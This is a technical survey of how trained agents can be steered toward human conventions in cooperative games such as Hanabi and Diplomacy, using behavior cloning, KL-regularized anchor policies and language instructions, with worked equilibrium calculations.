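# Using human data and language instructions to steer trained agents toward conventions people prefer

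## Why an agent that plays perfectly with itself can fail with people

People can do many cooperative tasks in several ways that work equally well but are incompatible with each other. For example, driving on the right is about as safe as driving on the left, as long as everyone on the road does the same. An artificial agent that joins people in such a task has to learn both how to do it well and which of the good ways its partners already use. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to give agents this knowledge, first from records of human play and later from instructions in plain language.

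Ordinary training doesn't teach an agent which convention people follow. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts an agent's policy (the rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation) so that the agent collects more reward. Suppose two approaching cars earn 1 point if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. More computing time does not help the agent learn which side people drive on, because both conventions earn the same reward. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) describes how self-driving cars trained this way would likely avoid each other in their virtual training world, then drive on the wrong side of the road in the society they enter.

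### Conventions and equilibria

A *best response* is the policy that scores highest with a fixed partner. When every player's policy is a best response to the others, the set of policies is an *equilibrium*, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. When two cars meet on a road, both keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping left.

A *convention* is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it helps only if the partners follow it too. The idea goes back to David Lewis (1969). *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) paraphrases his description of conventions as self-sustaining regularities that resolve a coordination problem among alternatives. The definition in *ConventionPlay* (2026) allows some conventions to earn far more than others. Lerer and Peysakhovich test whether two conventions are compatible by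 combining one player's part from one equilibrium with the other player's part from another. If the combination is not itself an equilibrium, the conventions are incompatible. For example, a driver who keeps right and a driver who keeps left earn 0 together, and either would gain by switching.

*Self-play* means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. *Cross-play* means testing it with partners it was not trained with. For two agents A and B in a two-player game, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the cross-play score as

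XP(A, B) = ½ (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)),

where J is the expected score and the subscripts say who sits in which seat. The self-play score is simply J(A₁, A₂). If independent training runs pick a side of the road at random, each agent scores 1 in self-play, and pairs of them average 0.5 in cross-play. With more options it gets worse. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten identical levers that pays 1 point if two strangers pull the same one. Self-play agents earn the full point with themselves and can expect about 0.1 with a stranger.

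### Why self-play is enough in chess

These problems don't arise in two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through self-play, without learning from human games. Such games can also have many equilibria, but *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that these equilibria are interchangeable.

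Let v be the highest score that the first player can guarantee whatever the second does. Every equilibrium policy for the first player secures at least v, and every equilibrium policy for the second player holds the first to at most v. The first player therefore still scores v when the two players use policies from different equilibria. An agent that has found any equilibrium can play against anyone without losing this guarantee.

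Human mistakes help an agent in competition but can hurt it in cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent makes the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative one, the agent makes the move that leads to 8 points if the human responds correctly, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst outcome available.

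### Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from two games. One is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, and each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. The team tries to build a stack in each color from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all of the partner's cards of one color or rank. Discarding a card or completing a stack returns a token. If a player plays a card that does not come next in its color, the team loses one of its three lives.

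The score is the number of cards successfully played, up to a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Bard and colleagues note that much of the earlier research instead counted the cards played up to that point. This choice greatly affects the scores of badly matched pairs, which often lose all their lives.

Players have too few hint tokens to tell each other the color and rank of every card they need, so good teams give their hints extra meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two partners who agree to name a card's color only when it is playable, so "green" also means "play it". Self-play agents develop codes too, but stranger ones. In one mismatched pair from experiments by Hu and colleagues (2020), an agent hinted the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean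 "play your second card".

Twelve agents from that self-play method, which differed in network design and random seed, averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. Agents can also agree among themselves on conventions that people cannot follow. In the same paper, the researchers picked a self-play agent that did well even in cross-play, scoring 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in seed. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then averaged 9.15 points with it. That score uses a lenient rule that lets a team keep its points after losing all its lives, which happened in 85% of games.

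### No-press Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game about control of Europe. In the "no-press" version, players exchange no messages. The map has 34 supply centers. Each player starts with three or four centers and the same number of units, and a player who holds 18 centers wins outright. All players give their orders at the same time. A unit may hold its place, move, convoy another unit across water, or support another unit's hold or move. The supported unit may belong to a rival, which lets players cooperate without talking. But a support order has to match the supported order exactly, so if two players try to cooperate and guess different targets, the support has no effect.

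If the game ends in a draw, the studies below use sum-of-squares scoring. A player with C centers receives C² divided by the sum of all the players' squared center counts. For example, a player with 10 centers against six players with 4 each scores 100/196, or 51%. Seven equally strong players average 1/7, or about 14.3%, which is the baseline for comparing other scores.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) effectively ran a controlled comparison of competition and cooperation. They trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data, on two forms of Diplomacy. In a two-player zero-sum variant, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%, after a statistical correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA scored 11% when placed among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games.

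A lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, so DORA's 11% in the reverse match is unlikely to mean only that it was a slightly weaker player. When the researchers trained DORA again from a different random seed, each version scored only 3% to 8% alone among six copies of the other. The two versions had the same algorithm, so a general lack of skill cannot explain the result. They had most likely settled into different equilibria.

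### Removing arbitrary choices, or supplying the human ones

One remedy is to stop the agent from settling ties arbitrarily. Other-play, the method of the 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues, trains the agent with a partner for whom the names of interchangeable things are swapped. In Hanabi, one player's red may be the other's blue, so a private code based on particular colors does not help. While self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), other-play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabelings φ that leave the game unchanged. If one of the ten levers gives a reward of only 0.9, other-play agents all choose it, because it is the only lever that two strangers can single out. In off-belief learning, from the 2021 paper by Hu and colleagues, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, but assumes competent play from then on. It therefore learns from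 a hint of "green" only that the card is green. These agents scored 20.92 in Hanabi self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Repeating the procedure, with agents at each new level interpreting past moves as if agents at the level below had made them, raised the scores to 24.10 and 23.76 by the fourth level.

This works for agents that meet other agents trained the same way, and results are still improving. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealized form of training, a strong enough bonus for randomness leads every run to the same joint policy. It also sets a new record for cross-play between seeds in Hanabi. Wolski and colleagues varied the code details of other-play in the card game Yokai and found that agents scored practically the same when paired across 11 implementations (4.85 points)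 as when paired within one (4.89).

Other-play also helps with people, up to a point. The board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent, against 9.15 with the self-play one. In the 2021 study, Hu and colleagues replaced the person with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human games. Self-play agents scored 0.83 with it, other-play agents 8.55 and fourth-level off-belief learning agents 16.76. These are large improvements over self-play, but the scores are still far below what the same agents achieve with each other.

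Choosing which side of the road to drive on shows why these methods must have a limit. Left and right are mirror images, so other-play can expect a score of no more than 0.5. Off-belief learning needs players who take turns. In a one-step game where both players move at once, it is identical to self-play, as its inventors say, and can settle on either side. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that other-play can leave ties between its own best policies, and adds a tie-breaking function for all parties to share, but a human driver does not share that function.

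People solve such problems with shared context. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same meeting place, because each knows the city and knows that the other does too. The 2020 formulation of Hu and colleagues excludes such knowledge by letting agents use the structure of the problem but not the names of things. That restriction makes sense for machines from different companies with nothing else in common, but it discards some of the most useful information for a machine that has to work with people.

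Language is the extreme case. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) observes that an agent trained by self-play in a game with free-form messages would almost certainly not learn to use English. Forbidding arbitrary choices does not help, because English is itself a huge collection of arbitrary choices. If any two words are interchangeable labels, an agent trained by other-play has no reason to attach a meaning to either.

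Agents that avoid conventions can also score lower. In a toy game from the off-belief learning paper, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Partners who agree on what the lamp means earn 10. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 every time, while self-play agents from different runs get +10 in about half of their pairings and −10 in the rest.

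Language models can fail to settle on the same convention even though they learn from human text. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested current models on nearly the same game. In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice used the lit lamp to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 as Bob thought "dog" was the natural reading. Cross-play between models scored well below the safe 5 points. This is a hard test because people have no established habit about this lamp. But it shows that a model can't rely on its own sense of what is natural to predict what its partner will do.

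Fukushima and Puphal compared how often played Hanabi cards fail with the rate predicted from the literal content of the hints. People's failure rate was 26 percentage points lower than predicted. The gap was under 2 points for first-level off-belief agents and 22 for fifth-level agents. In situations common to people and agents, second-level agents matched human habits about as closely as fifth-level agents did. No level learned the hint that points to a card other than the one it touches. After color hints of this kind, people beat the literal prediction by 61 points and fifth-level agents by 14. These plays are rare, and the human players belong to an online community that teaches its conventions, so casual players may well differ.

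The other remedy is to give the agent the conventions that people already use, which requires evidence about its partners. Lerer and Peysakhovich added a small sample of observed behavior to training in a simulated traffic game. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) used a written instruction instead. When recordings of human play exist, the usual first step is *behavior cloning*, supervised learning that predicts the human's action from the situation the human saw. The clone can then serve as an *anchor policy*, written τ, which is a fixed policy that the agent is penalized for departing from. In piKL, a search method for games such as Diplomacy, the agent maximizes its reward minus λ times its distance from τ, so λ sets how much reward the agent gives up to stay close to τ.

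The distance is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution over actions is from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a)), summed over the actions a.

If recorded drivers kept right nine times in ten, τ gives 0.9 to right and 0.1 to left. A policy that copies these probabilities has a divergence of 0. One that always keeps right has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), about 0.11. One that chooses by coin flip has 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.51, and one that always keeps left has ln(1/0.1), about 2.30. If τ gives an action a probability of exactly zero, any policy that ever takes that action has infinite divergence, even if it is a good action that nobody happened to try during the recording. Swapping the order of the two policies changes the result. With τ first, the coin flip has a divergence of 0.37.

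## Learning the anchor policy from human play

Behavior cloning turns records of human play into a policy that can serve as the anchor τ. It needs no reward signal and no simulator, only a list of situations and the action a person took in each. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built a clone of Hanabi players that illustrates the method and its weaknesses.

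### From game records to a policy

The researchers obtained about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from BoardGameArena, a website for playing board games online. They took every game from a certain period, without filtering by skill or result. They set aside 1,000 games to decide when to stop training and 4,000 for the final test. The remaining 235,000 or so had a mean score of 15.88 out of 25. Even unfiltered records can be a skewed sample of how people play, though. Bard and colleagues informally observed that players in online Hanabi rooms often quit once a perfect score was out of reach.

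Each game gives two training sequences, one per player, because the players see different cards. Each sequence lists what that player saw and did on every turn. A neural network with a memory takes this sequence as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. Two-player Hanabi has at most 20 possible actions on a turn: playing or discarding one of five cards, or hinting one of five colors or five ranks.

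Training minimizes the *cross-entropy loss*, which on each turn is −ln τ(a), where τ(a) is the probability the network gives to the action a that the person took. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and 4.61 if it is 0.01. If seven in ten people play a card in some situation and the other three give a hint, the average loss is −0.7 ln τ(play) − 0.3 ln τ(hint), which is lowest when τ(play) is 0.7 and τ(hint) is 0.3. With enough data, the clone therefore learns how often people choose each action, including the bad ones.

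Before feeding each game to the network, the program randomly shuffles the five colors in both the situations and the recorded actions, as other-play does. There are 120 such permutations, so the network can train on many versions of one game. In their 2021 paper, Hu and colleagues measured the benefit on an earlier clone trained on games from the same site. Shuffling raised its self-play score from 19.93 to 21.01 with two players and from 13.07 to 17.46 with three, for which they had fewer than half as many games.

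Shuffling also erases any habit tied to a particular color. If people choosing between two equally useful hints named red seven times in ten, the shuffled data would show an even split, and the clone could not learn the preference. Habits that don't depend on which color is involved survive, such as hinting a color rather than a rank to mean "play this card". Shuffling is probably still worthwhile in Hanabi, because the rules treat all colors alike. In traffic, mirroring left and right in the same way would erase the convention the clone is supposed to learn.

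Training stopped when accuracy on the 1,000 validation games peaked. On the test games, the clone's most likely action matched the person's 63.63% of the time. Two copies of the clone playing together averaged 19.72 points.

### Why the likeliest move beats the average player

That score is almost four points higher than the average of the games the clone learned from. The difference comes from how the clone picks its moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) reports that the clone scores 19.72 when it always takes the likeliest action, but only 8.81 when it samples actions according to its probabilities.

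Suppose that 60% of players find the good move in some position and the other 40% split among eight bad ones. A clone that samples its moves finds the good move 60% of the time, like the average player, but one that always takes the most likely move finds it every time, in effect by majority vote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that sampling from the average of several players' policies can never beat the best of those players, while taking the most likely move can.

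Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks on games from the chess site Lichess, using only players below a rating cap. When the networks almost always played the most likely move, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its cap, which they connect to a lack of diversity in its data. Choosing the most likely move works like a vote among the players, so it only removes mistakes that differ from player to player. If 55% of players make the same tempting error, a clone that plays the most likely move makes that error every time.

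Sampling scores far below the human average of 15.88, even though a perfect copy of the players should score about the same as they do. Jacob and colleagues examined the games and found that the clone often sampled unlikely actions that were mistakes, and that it had also learned from bad moves in the data. Even infrequent mistakes can ruin a game of Hanabi, because three failed plays reduce the score to zero. A clone that makes a failed play on 5% of its turns will make three in a 60-turn game on average.

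The KL penalty compares whole distributions, so an agent that stays close to τ is imitating the policy that scores 8.81, including its mistakes, rather than the version that scores 19.72.

### Why clones fall short of strong players

Cloning works less well on strong players, and the clearest evidence comes from chess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) presents Maia, a set of nine models cloned from human play. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games within one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. A Maia model takes in the position and the last six moves by each side, then predicts the most likely human move without looking ahead. Each model was most accurate on players near its own band, where it predicted about 51% to 53% of moves. Leela, an engine trained by self-play, predicted at most 46%, and the conventional engine Stockfish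 about 41%.

However, a network that predicts a player's moves about half the time may still play better or worse than that player. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia models seem to outplay the people they imitate, as we would expect from the majority vote. The strongest one falls hundreds of rating points short of the 1900-rated players it imitates, except in bullet chess, where players have very little time to think and rely on intuition. This is good evidence that the model falls short because it lacks planning, since a network can copy quick judgments more easily than the results of long calculation. In Go, clones of top players have reached only a middling expert level on online servers. Adding a search that looks ahead but stays close to the clone's choices can recover much of the lost strength.

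Mixed skill is also a problem because the BoardGameArena clone has to predict beginners and experts with one network. Unless the moves so far reveal a player's skill, its output is a blend of the two. In chess, the Maia models for players rated 1100 and 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions, compared with 79% for the most similar pairs tested, so skill changes what a clone should predict. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate models with a single one that takes the players' skill as an input. It matches or beats all the other models at every skill level, but it needs a rating for each player.

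A clone's mistake may also lead to a position that people rarely reach, where the clone has little training data and is likely to make another mistake. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained clones on 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from hanab.live, a site whose players follow a documented set of conventions. The human games averaged 22.94 points. When the clones played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 70.92% of games on average. The two-player clones, trained on more than twice as many games, scored zero in 11% and 18%.

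The lowest score in those three-player human games was 2, so the clones had never trained on a game in which the team lost all its lives. One of them averaged 7.19 points with its own copies but 18.92 with two steadier partners that the researchers had trained to stay close to human play. It had evidently learned many of the conventions, but three copies could not recover from their own mistakes. The three-player BoardGameArena clone averaged 17.46 in self-play, even though it learned from a site with fewer experts. It trained on more games, and weaker players may also leave more examples of how to continue after a mistake. The available results cannot separate these explanations.

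Clones also learn rare conventions poorly. Fukushima and Puphal trained Hanabi clones on between 1,700 and 18,300 games. The clones reproduced the frequent conventions, which people share with trained agents, but not the less frequent ones that set people apart. On those, the values measured for the clones differed from those for people by tens of percentage points. For example, the clones played cards that nobody had hinted, but not in the same situations as people. Anchoring an agent to such a clone does little to help it learn these conventions.

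If a person is available during training, they can demonstrate what to do in the positions the agents reach. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a person controls one agent at a time while its teammates follow their current policies. In the paper's experiments, 30 to 50 demonstrations per agent were enough for good performance. The demonstrator's skill limits the result, and researchers who have only old game records cannot use the method.

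### When the data mix incompatible conventions

A clone trained on the play of flawless players can still be poor if those players follow different conventions. Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob whether his newest card is playable, which it is half the time. In six pairs out of ten, a rank hint means "play it" and a color hint means "keep it". The other four pairs use the reverse code. Every pair uses its own code without error.

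A clone trained on all these pairs cannot tell which code is in use. As Alice with a playable card to point out, it gives a rank hint 60% of the time and a color hint 40% of the time. As Bob, it plays the card after 60% of rank hints and 40% of color hints. If two copies sample their actions, they succeed with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

So the clone succeeds barely more than half the time, even though the players it imitates never fail. If both copies take the most likely action instead, they always use the majority code and succeed every time. But with human partners this clone succeeds only 60% of the time, because it always fails with people who use the other code, so a high self-play score can hide poor performance with people.

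The blend also makes a weak anchor because it only slightly favors the majority code. When the card is playable, a policy that always uses the majority code has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, from the clone's choice of hints, while one that always uses the minority code has a divergence of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92.

A clone's output may be mixed even when its training data follow a single convention. The 2021 clone from Hu and colleagues hints sometimes by color and sometimes by rank, but its choice depends on the situation, so it could be following one richer convention.

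When actions are continuous, the average can be an action that nobody took. If half of drivers pass a parked truck one meter to the left and half pass one meter to the right, the best-fitting single bell curve is centered on the truck. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) points to imitation methods that learn several distinct styles of behavior instead of one average.

Memory can help as well. Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022), in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, describe the right policy as a weighted mixture of how an expert would respond to each type of partner:

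π(a | s, D) = Σ π_expert(a | s, φ) p(φ | D), summed over the partner types φ,

where s is the situation and D is what the partner has done so far. In the hint example, suppose each pair follows its code only 90% of the time. If Bob gets a rank hint and the card turns out to be playable, the probability that Alice uses the majority code rises from 60% to 0.54/0.58, or 93%. The Hanabi clones read the whole game so far, so they can make this kind of inference to some extent. It doesn't help on the first few turns, when the partner has not yet revealed anything.

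### Confident errors away from the data

The penalty uses τ in every situation the agent reaches during training, including ones no person in the data faced. In those situations, an ideal anchor would spread its probability over many actions and leave the agent free to explore, but neural clones can put nearly all of theirs on a narrow range. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose actions are continuous, such as how hard to drive each joint. Their clones output a bell curve over actions, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Standard training fits the curve to the demonstrations but does nothing to keep it wide elsewhere, and σ shrank toward zero away from the data.

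For two bell curves, the divergence is

D(π ‖ τ) = ln(σ_τ/σ_π) + (σ_π² + (μ_π − μ_τ)²) / (2σ_τ²) − ½.

Suppose the agent's mean is 0.5 away from the anchor's and the agent's standard deviation is 0.1. The divergence is about 1.6 if the anchor's standard deviation is 0.5, 12.5 if it is 0.1, and about 1,297 if it is 0.01. The penalty then outweighs the reward and pulls the agent toward the clone's baseless guess. Rudner and colleagues show that the training updates also blow up as the anchor's variance shrinks. When they kept an anchor's mean fixed and reduced its variance, learning became unstable and scores fell.

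Setting a minimum for the variance keeps the penalty finite, but the anchor still pulls the agent toward bad actions in unfamiliar situations. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse either. Rudner and colleagues propose using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, they gave all the anchors the same mean and varied only the method of estimating uncertainty. The agents succeeded at most 20% of the time with neural estimates and nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process.

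The Gaussian process takes more computation as the data grows. With 15,000 data points, a round of training took 46.5 seconds instead of 12. The BoardGameArena records contain millions of moves, so the method would not transfer easily to them. The experiments also tested motor skills, not conventions.

A milder version of the problem can arise in Hanabi and Diplomacy, where the clone assigns a probability to each discrete action instead of using a bell curve. If the clone gives a good move a probability of 0.0001 in a position it has never seen, an agent that always plays that move has a divergence of about 9.2. With λ = 1, the move would have to be worth about 9.2 points more than the clone's choice to justify playing it. Mixing 5% of random play over 20 actions into the anchor would cap the divergence at about 6, but the anchor would still favor the wrong move.

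In their later Hanabi work, Dizdarević and colleagues reverse the order and compute D(τ ‖ π). The penalty is then small when the agent tries a move that the clone gives almost no probability, but large when the agent drops a move that the clone gives high probability. A confidently wrong clone can therefore still hold the agent back.

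## How the penalty chooses between equilibria, and when it does not

A clone of human play influences the agent only through the penalty, so its value depends on how the penalty changes the agent's choices. For a single decision, a short formula gives this change. When two agents learn together, each one's best action depends on what the other does, so a penalty large enough to make an agent choose what people prefer in a single decision can still leave both agents on a convention that people rarely use.

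### A single decision

Let Q(a) be the total reward the agent expects after taking action a. The agent picks the probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π ‖ τ), summed over the actions a.

The solution is

π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ) over all actions b, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the formula to get Q(a) = λ ln(π*(a)/τ(a)) + λ ln Z, and put that into the objective. The anchor cancels, leaving λ ln Z − λ D(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum. The same formula applies to a language model that developers train on human preferences while penalizing it for drifting from its starting version. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, builds on it to study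 groups of such models.

As λ grows, exp(Q(a)/λ) approaches 1 for every action, and the agent copies τ. As λ shrinks toward zero, the agent puts all its probability on the action with the highest Q. If several actions tie for the highest Q, the agent divides its probability among them in proportion to τ.

The effect of λ depends on its size relative to the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ that works in one game may not work in another with a different scoring scale.

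An agent that always takes its most likely action picks the one with the largest τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), which is also the one with the largest

Q(a) + λ ln τ(a).

Suppose people prefer action 1 but action 2 earns more. The agent still takes action 1 if

Q(2) − Q(1) < λ ln(τ(1)/τ(2)).

The right-hand side is the agent's tolerance, the most reward it will give up to do what people do. With λ = 0.1 and human probabilities of 0.90 for action 1 and 0.05 for action 2, the tolerance is 0.1 × ln 18, or about 0.29 points. If action 2 earns 0.2 points more, the agent keeps to action 1, but if it earns 0.4 more, the agent switches. An agent that samples from π* shifts more gradually. It favors action 1 by 2.4 to 1 when action 2 earns 0.2 points more, and action 2 by 3 to 1 when action 2 earns 0.4 more.

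Because the tolerance depends on the logarithm of the odds, even a very confident clone raises it only slightly. If people preferred action 1 by 180 to 1 instead of 18 to 1, the tolerance would rise by 0.23 points.

### Which way round to measure the distance

piKL uses D(π ‖ τ), as does DiL-piKL, an extension by Bakhtin and colleagues that draws λ from a probability distribution instead of fixing it. The reverse, D(τ ‖ π), is implicit in Monte Carlo tree search, the method that chess and Go programs use to explore possible continuations, when a learned policy guides the search. Dizdarević and colleagues also use the reverse in their Hanabi work.

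With the reverse penalty, the solution has a different shape. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so Q(a) + λτ(a)/π(a) must equal the same constant α for every action. This gives

π(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − Q(a)),

with α chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. The table compares the two solutions for an agent with two actions, λ = 0.1, and an anchor that takes the human-favored action 90% of the time.

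| Reward lost by taking the human-favored action | Its probability under D(π ‖ τ) | Its probability under D(τ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 18% |
| 1.0 | 0.04% | 9% |

Under the reverse penalty, the agent moves away from the human action sooner when that action loses only a little reward, but it always leaves the action some probability. This may help if the action belongs to a convention that partners rely on. If the action is just a common mistake, an agent that samples its moves will keep making it.

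Jacob and colleagues chose D(π ‖ τ) for piKL because it made the theory and implementation easier, and they report that the exact form was not critical in their uses. The tree-search objective in their paper has a plus sign before λD(τ ‖ π), which would reward the agent for moving away from the human policy. Their text describes a penalty, so the sign should be a minus.

### Two players who have to match

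So far Q has been fixed, but in a cooperative task it depends on the partner. In the earlier matching game with two approaching cars, both players score 1 point if they choose the same side. Suppose people go Left 60% of the time, so τ assigns probability 0.6 to Left and 0.4 to Right. The numbers below come from solving this game directly, not from a published experiment.

A *regularized equilibrium* is an equilibrium of the game in which each player's reward includes the penalty for leaving the anchor. If the partner goes Left with probability p, Left is worth p and Right is worth 1 − p, a difference of 2p − 1. The formula for π* then gives

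ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.405 + (2p − 1)/λ,

where 0.405 is ln(0.6/0.4). Both players must have the same p. If one went Left more often than the other, the other would have the stronger reason to go Left, which is a contradiction.

| λ | Probability of Left at the human-favored equilibrium | How often the players match there | Other equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 57% | none |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 77% | none |
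| just above 0.335 | 0.96 | 92% | none |
| 0.1 | 0.99997 | over 99.9% | 0.475 and 0.00007 |

At λ = 1, the players follow the human convention but coordinate badly. They match 57% of the time, hardly better than the 52% for two copies of the anchor. At λ = 0.1, they coordinate almost perfectly, but they may do so on Right, because both players going Right is also a regularized equilibrium despite the penalty and people's preference for Left.

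The players can get stuck on Right. By the tolerance formula, a player with λ = 0.1 gives up at most 0.1 × ln 1.5, or about 0.04 points, to take the human-favored action. Switching to Left when the partner almost always goes Right would lose that player nearly a full point. Both players would be slightly better off, after penalties, if they moved to Left together, but neither gains by moving alone.

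The Left equilibrium is unique only when λ exceeds about 0.335. Near that value, players who randomize still fail to coordinate about 8% of the time. They can avoid this loss by always playing their most likely action after training, which is Left for both.

Taking the most likely action during training has the opposite effect. If the partner always goes Right, Right is worth 1 and Left is worth 0, and a player that picks the largest Q(a) + λ ln τ(a) stays on Right until λ ln 1.5 exceeds 1, which happens at a λ of about 2.47. Players who randomize switch to Left at a much lower λ because each sometimes sees the other go Left, which makes Left worth more.

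When the human preference is clearer, a weaker penalty can rule out the wrong equilibrium. If people go Left 90% of the time, the Left equilibrium is the only one above λ ≈ 0.18, and near that value players who randomize match 99.9% of the time. A clone trained on a blend of conventions requires a much stronger penalty to rule out the wrong equilibrium, so it does more harm here than the single-decision formula suggests.

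### Lowering λ over time

The agent can get both the human convention and good coordination if λ starts large and falls slowly. At λ = 1, the only equilibrium is at p ≈ 0.68. If the players then repeatedly lower λ a little and settle again from where they are, they move down the second column of the table and end up playing Left almost all the time. Other equilibria first appear at λ ≈ 0.335, near p = 0.21, when the players are already at 0.96.

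If λ is 0.1 from the beginning, the result depends on the starting policy. Two copies of one agent that keep adjusting to each other end up on Left if they start above p = 0.475 and on Right if they start below it. An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting policies that lead to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich use samples of human behavior to enlarge the basin of the human convention.

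Slowly lowering λ does not always preserve the human convention, though. Suppose matching on Right earns r points instead of 1. At a very large λ, both players copy the anchor, so Left earns 0.6 on average and Right earns 0.4r. As λ falls, both shift toward whichever action earns more against the anchor, which makes that action even better for the other player. They therefore stay with Left if r is below 1.5 and switch to Right if it is above. If the anchor played Left 90% of the time, the threshold would be 9. In this game, the players end up choosing the same action as an agent that plays a best response to the anchor.

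Economists have studied similar paths for decades. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players make mistakes, and the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff it loses. Jacob and colleagues point out that piKL leads to such an equilibrium when the anchor gives every action the same probability. The equivalent of λ is usually called the temperature, and lowering it from infinity to zero traces a path from random play to an equilibrium of the original game.

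With a 50/50 anchor, this path favors neither Left nor Right. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) analyzes a two-action model equivalent to the matching game with this anchor. Above a temperature of 0.5, the only equilibrium is for every player to pick Left or Right with equal probability. Below 0.5, two more equilibria appear, and the outcome depends on the path the players took. A human anchor that puts 60% on Left is enough to turn the path toward Left.

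John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *tracing procedure* (1988) also starts from a prior guess about how everyone will play. At first, each player responds only to that guess. The procedure then gradually replaces the guess with the other players' actual strategies, and each player adjusts along the way. If the guess is 60% Left, Left is the best response at the start and remains so to the end. The tracing procedure puts the prior into a player's beliefs about others, while the KL penalty pulls the player's own policy toward it.

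### What the theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues prove two main results about piKL. One limits how far the agent can move from the anchor. Let T be the number of rounds of the algorithm and R the agent's *regret*, meaning how much more penalized reward it could have earned over those rounds with the best single policy. If the agent's rewards span at most D points, its average policy π̄ satisfies

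D(π̄ ‖ τ) ≤ (R/T + D)/λ.

The average regret R/T shrinks toward zero, so the bound approaches D/λ. This result holds for any number of players with any mix of shared and opposed interests, whatever the other players do.

But we can't tell from the bound which convention the agent will follow. In the matching game, D is 1, so at λ = 0.1 the bound is 10. A policy that always goes Right has a divergence of only ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Even at λ = 1, the bound is too loose to rule that policy out, although the equilibrium calculation does rule it out.

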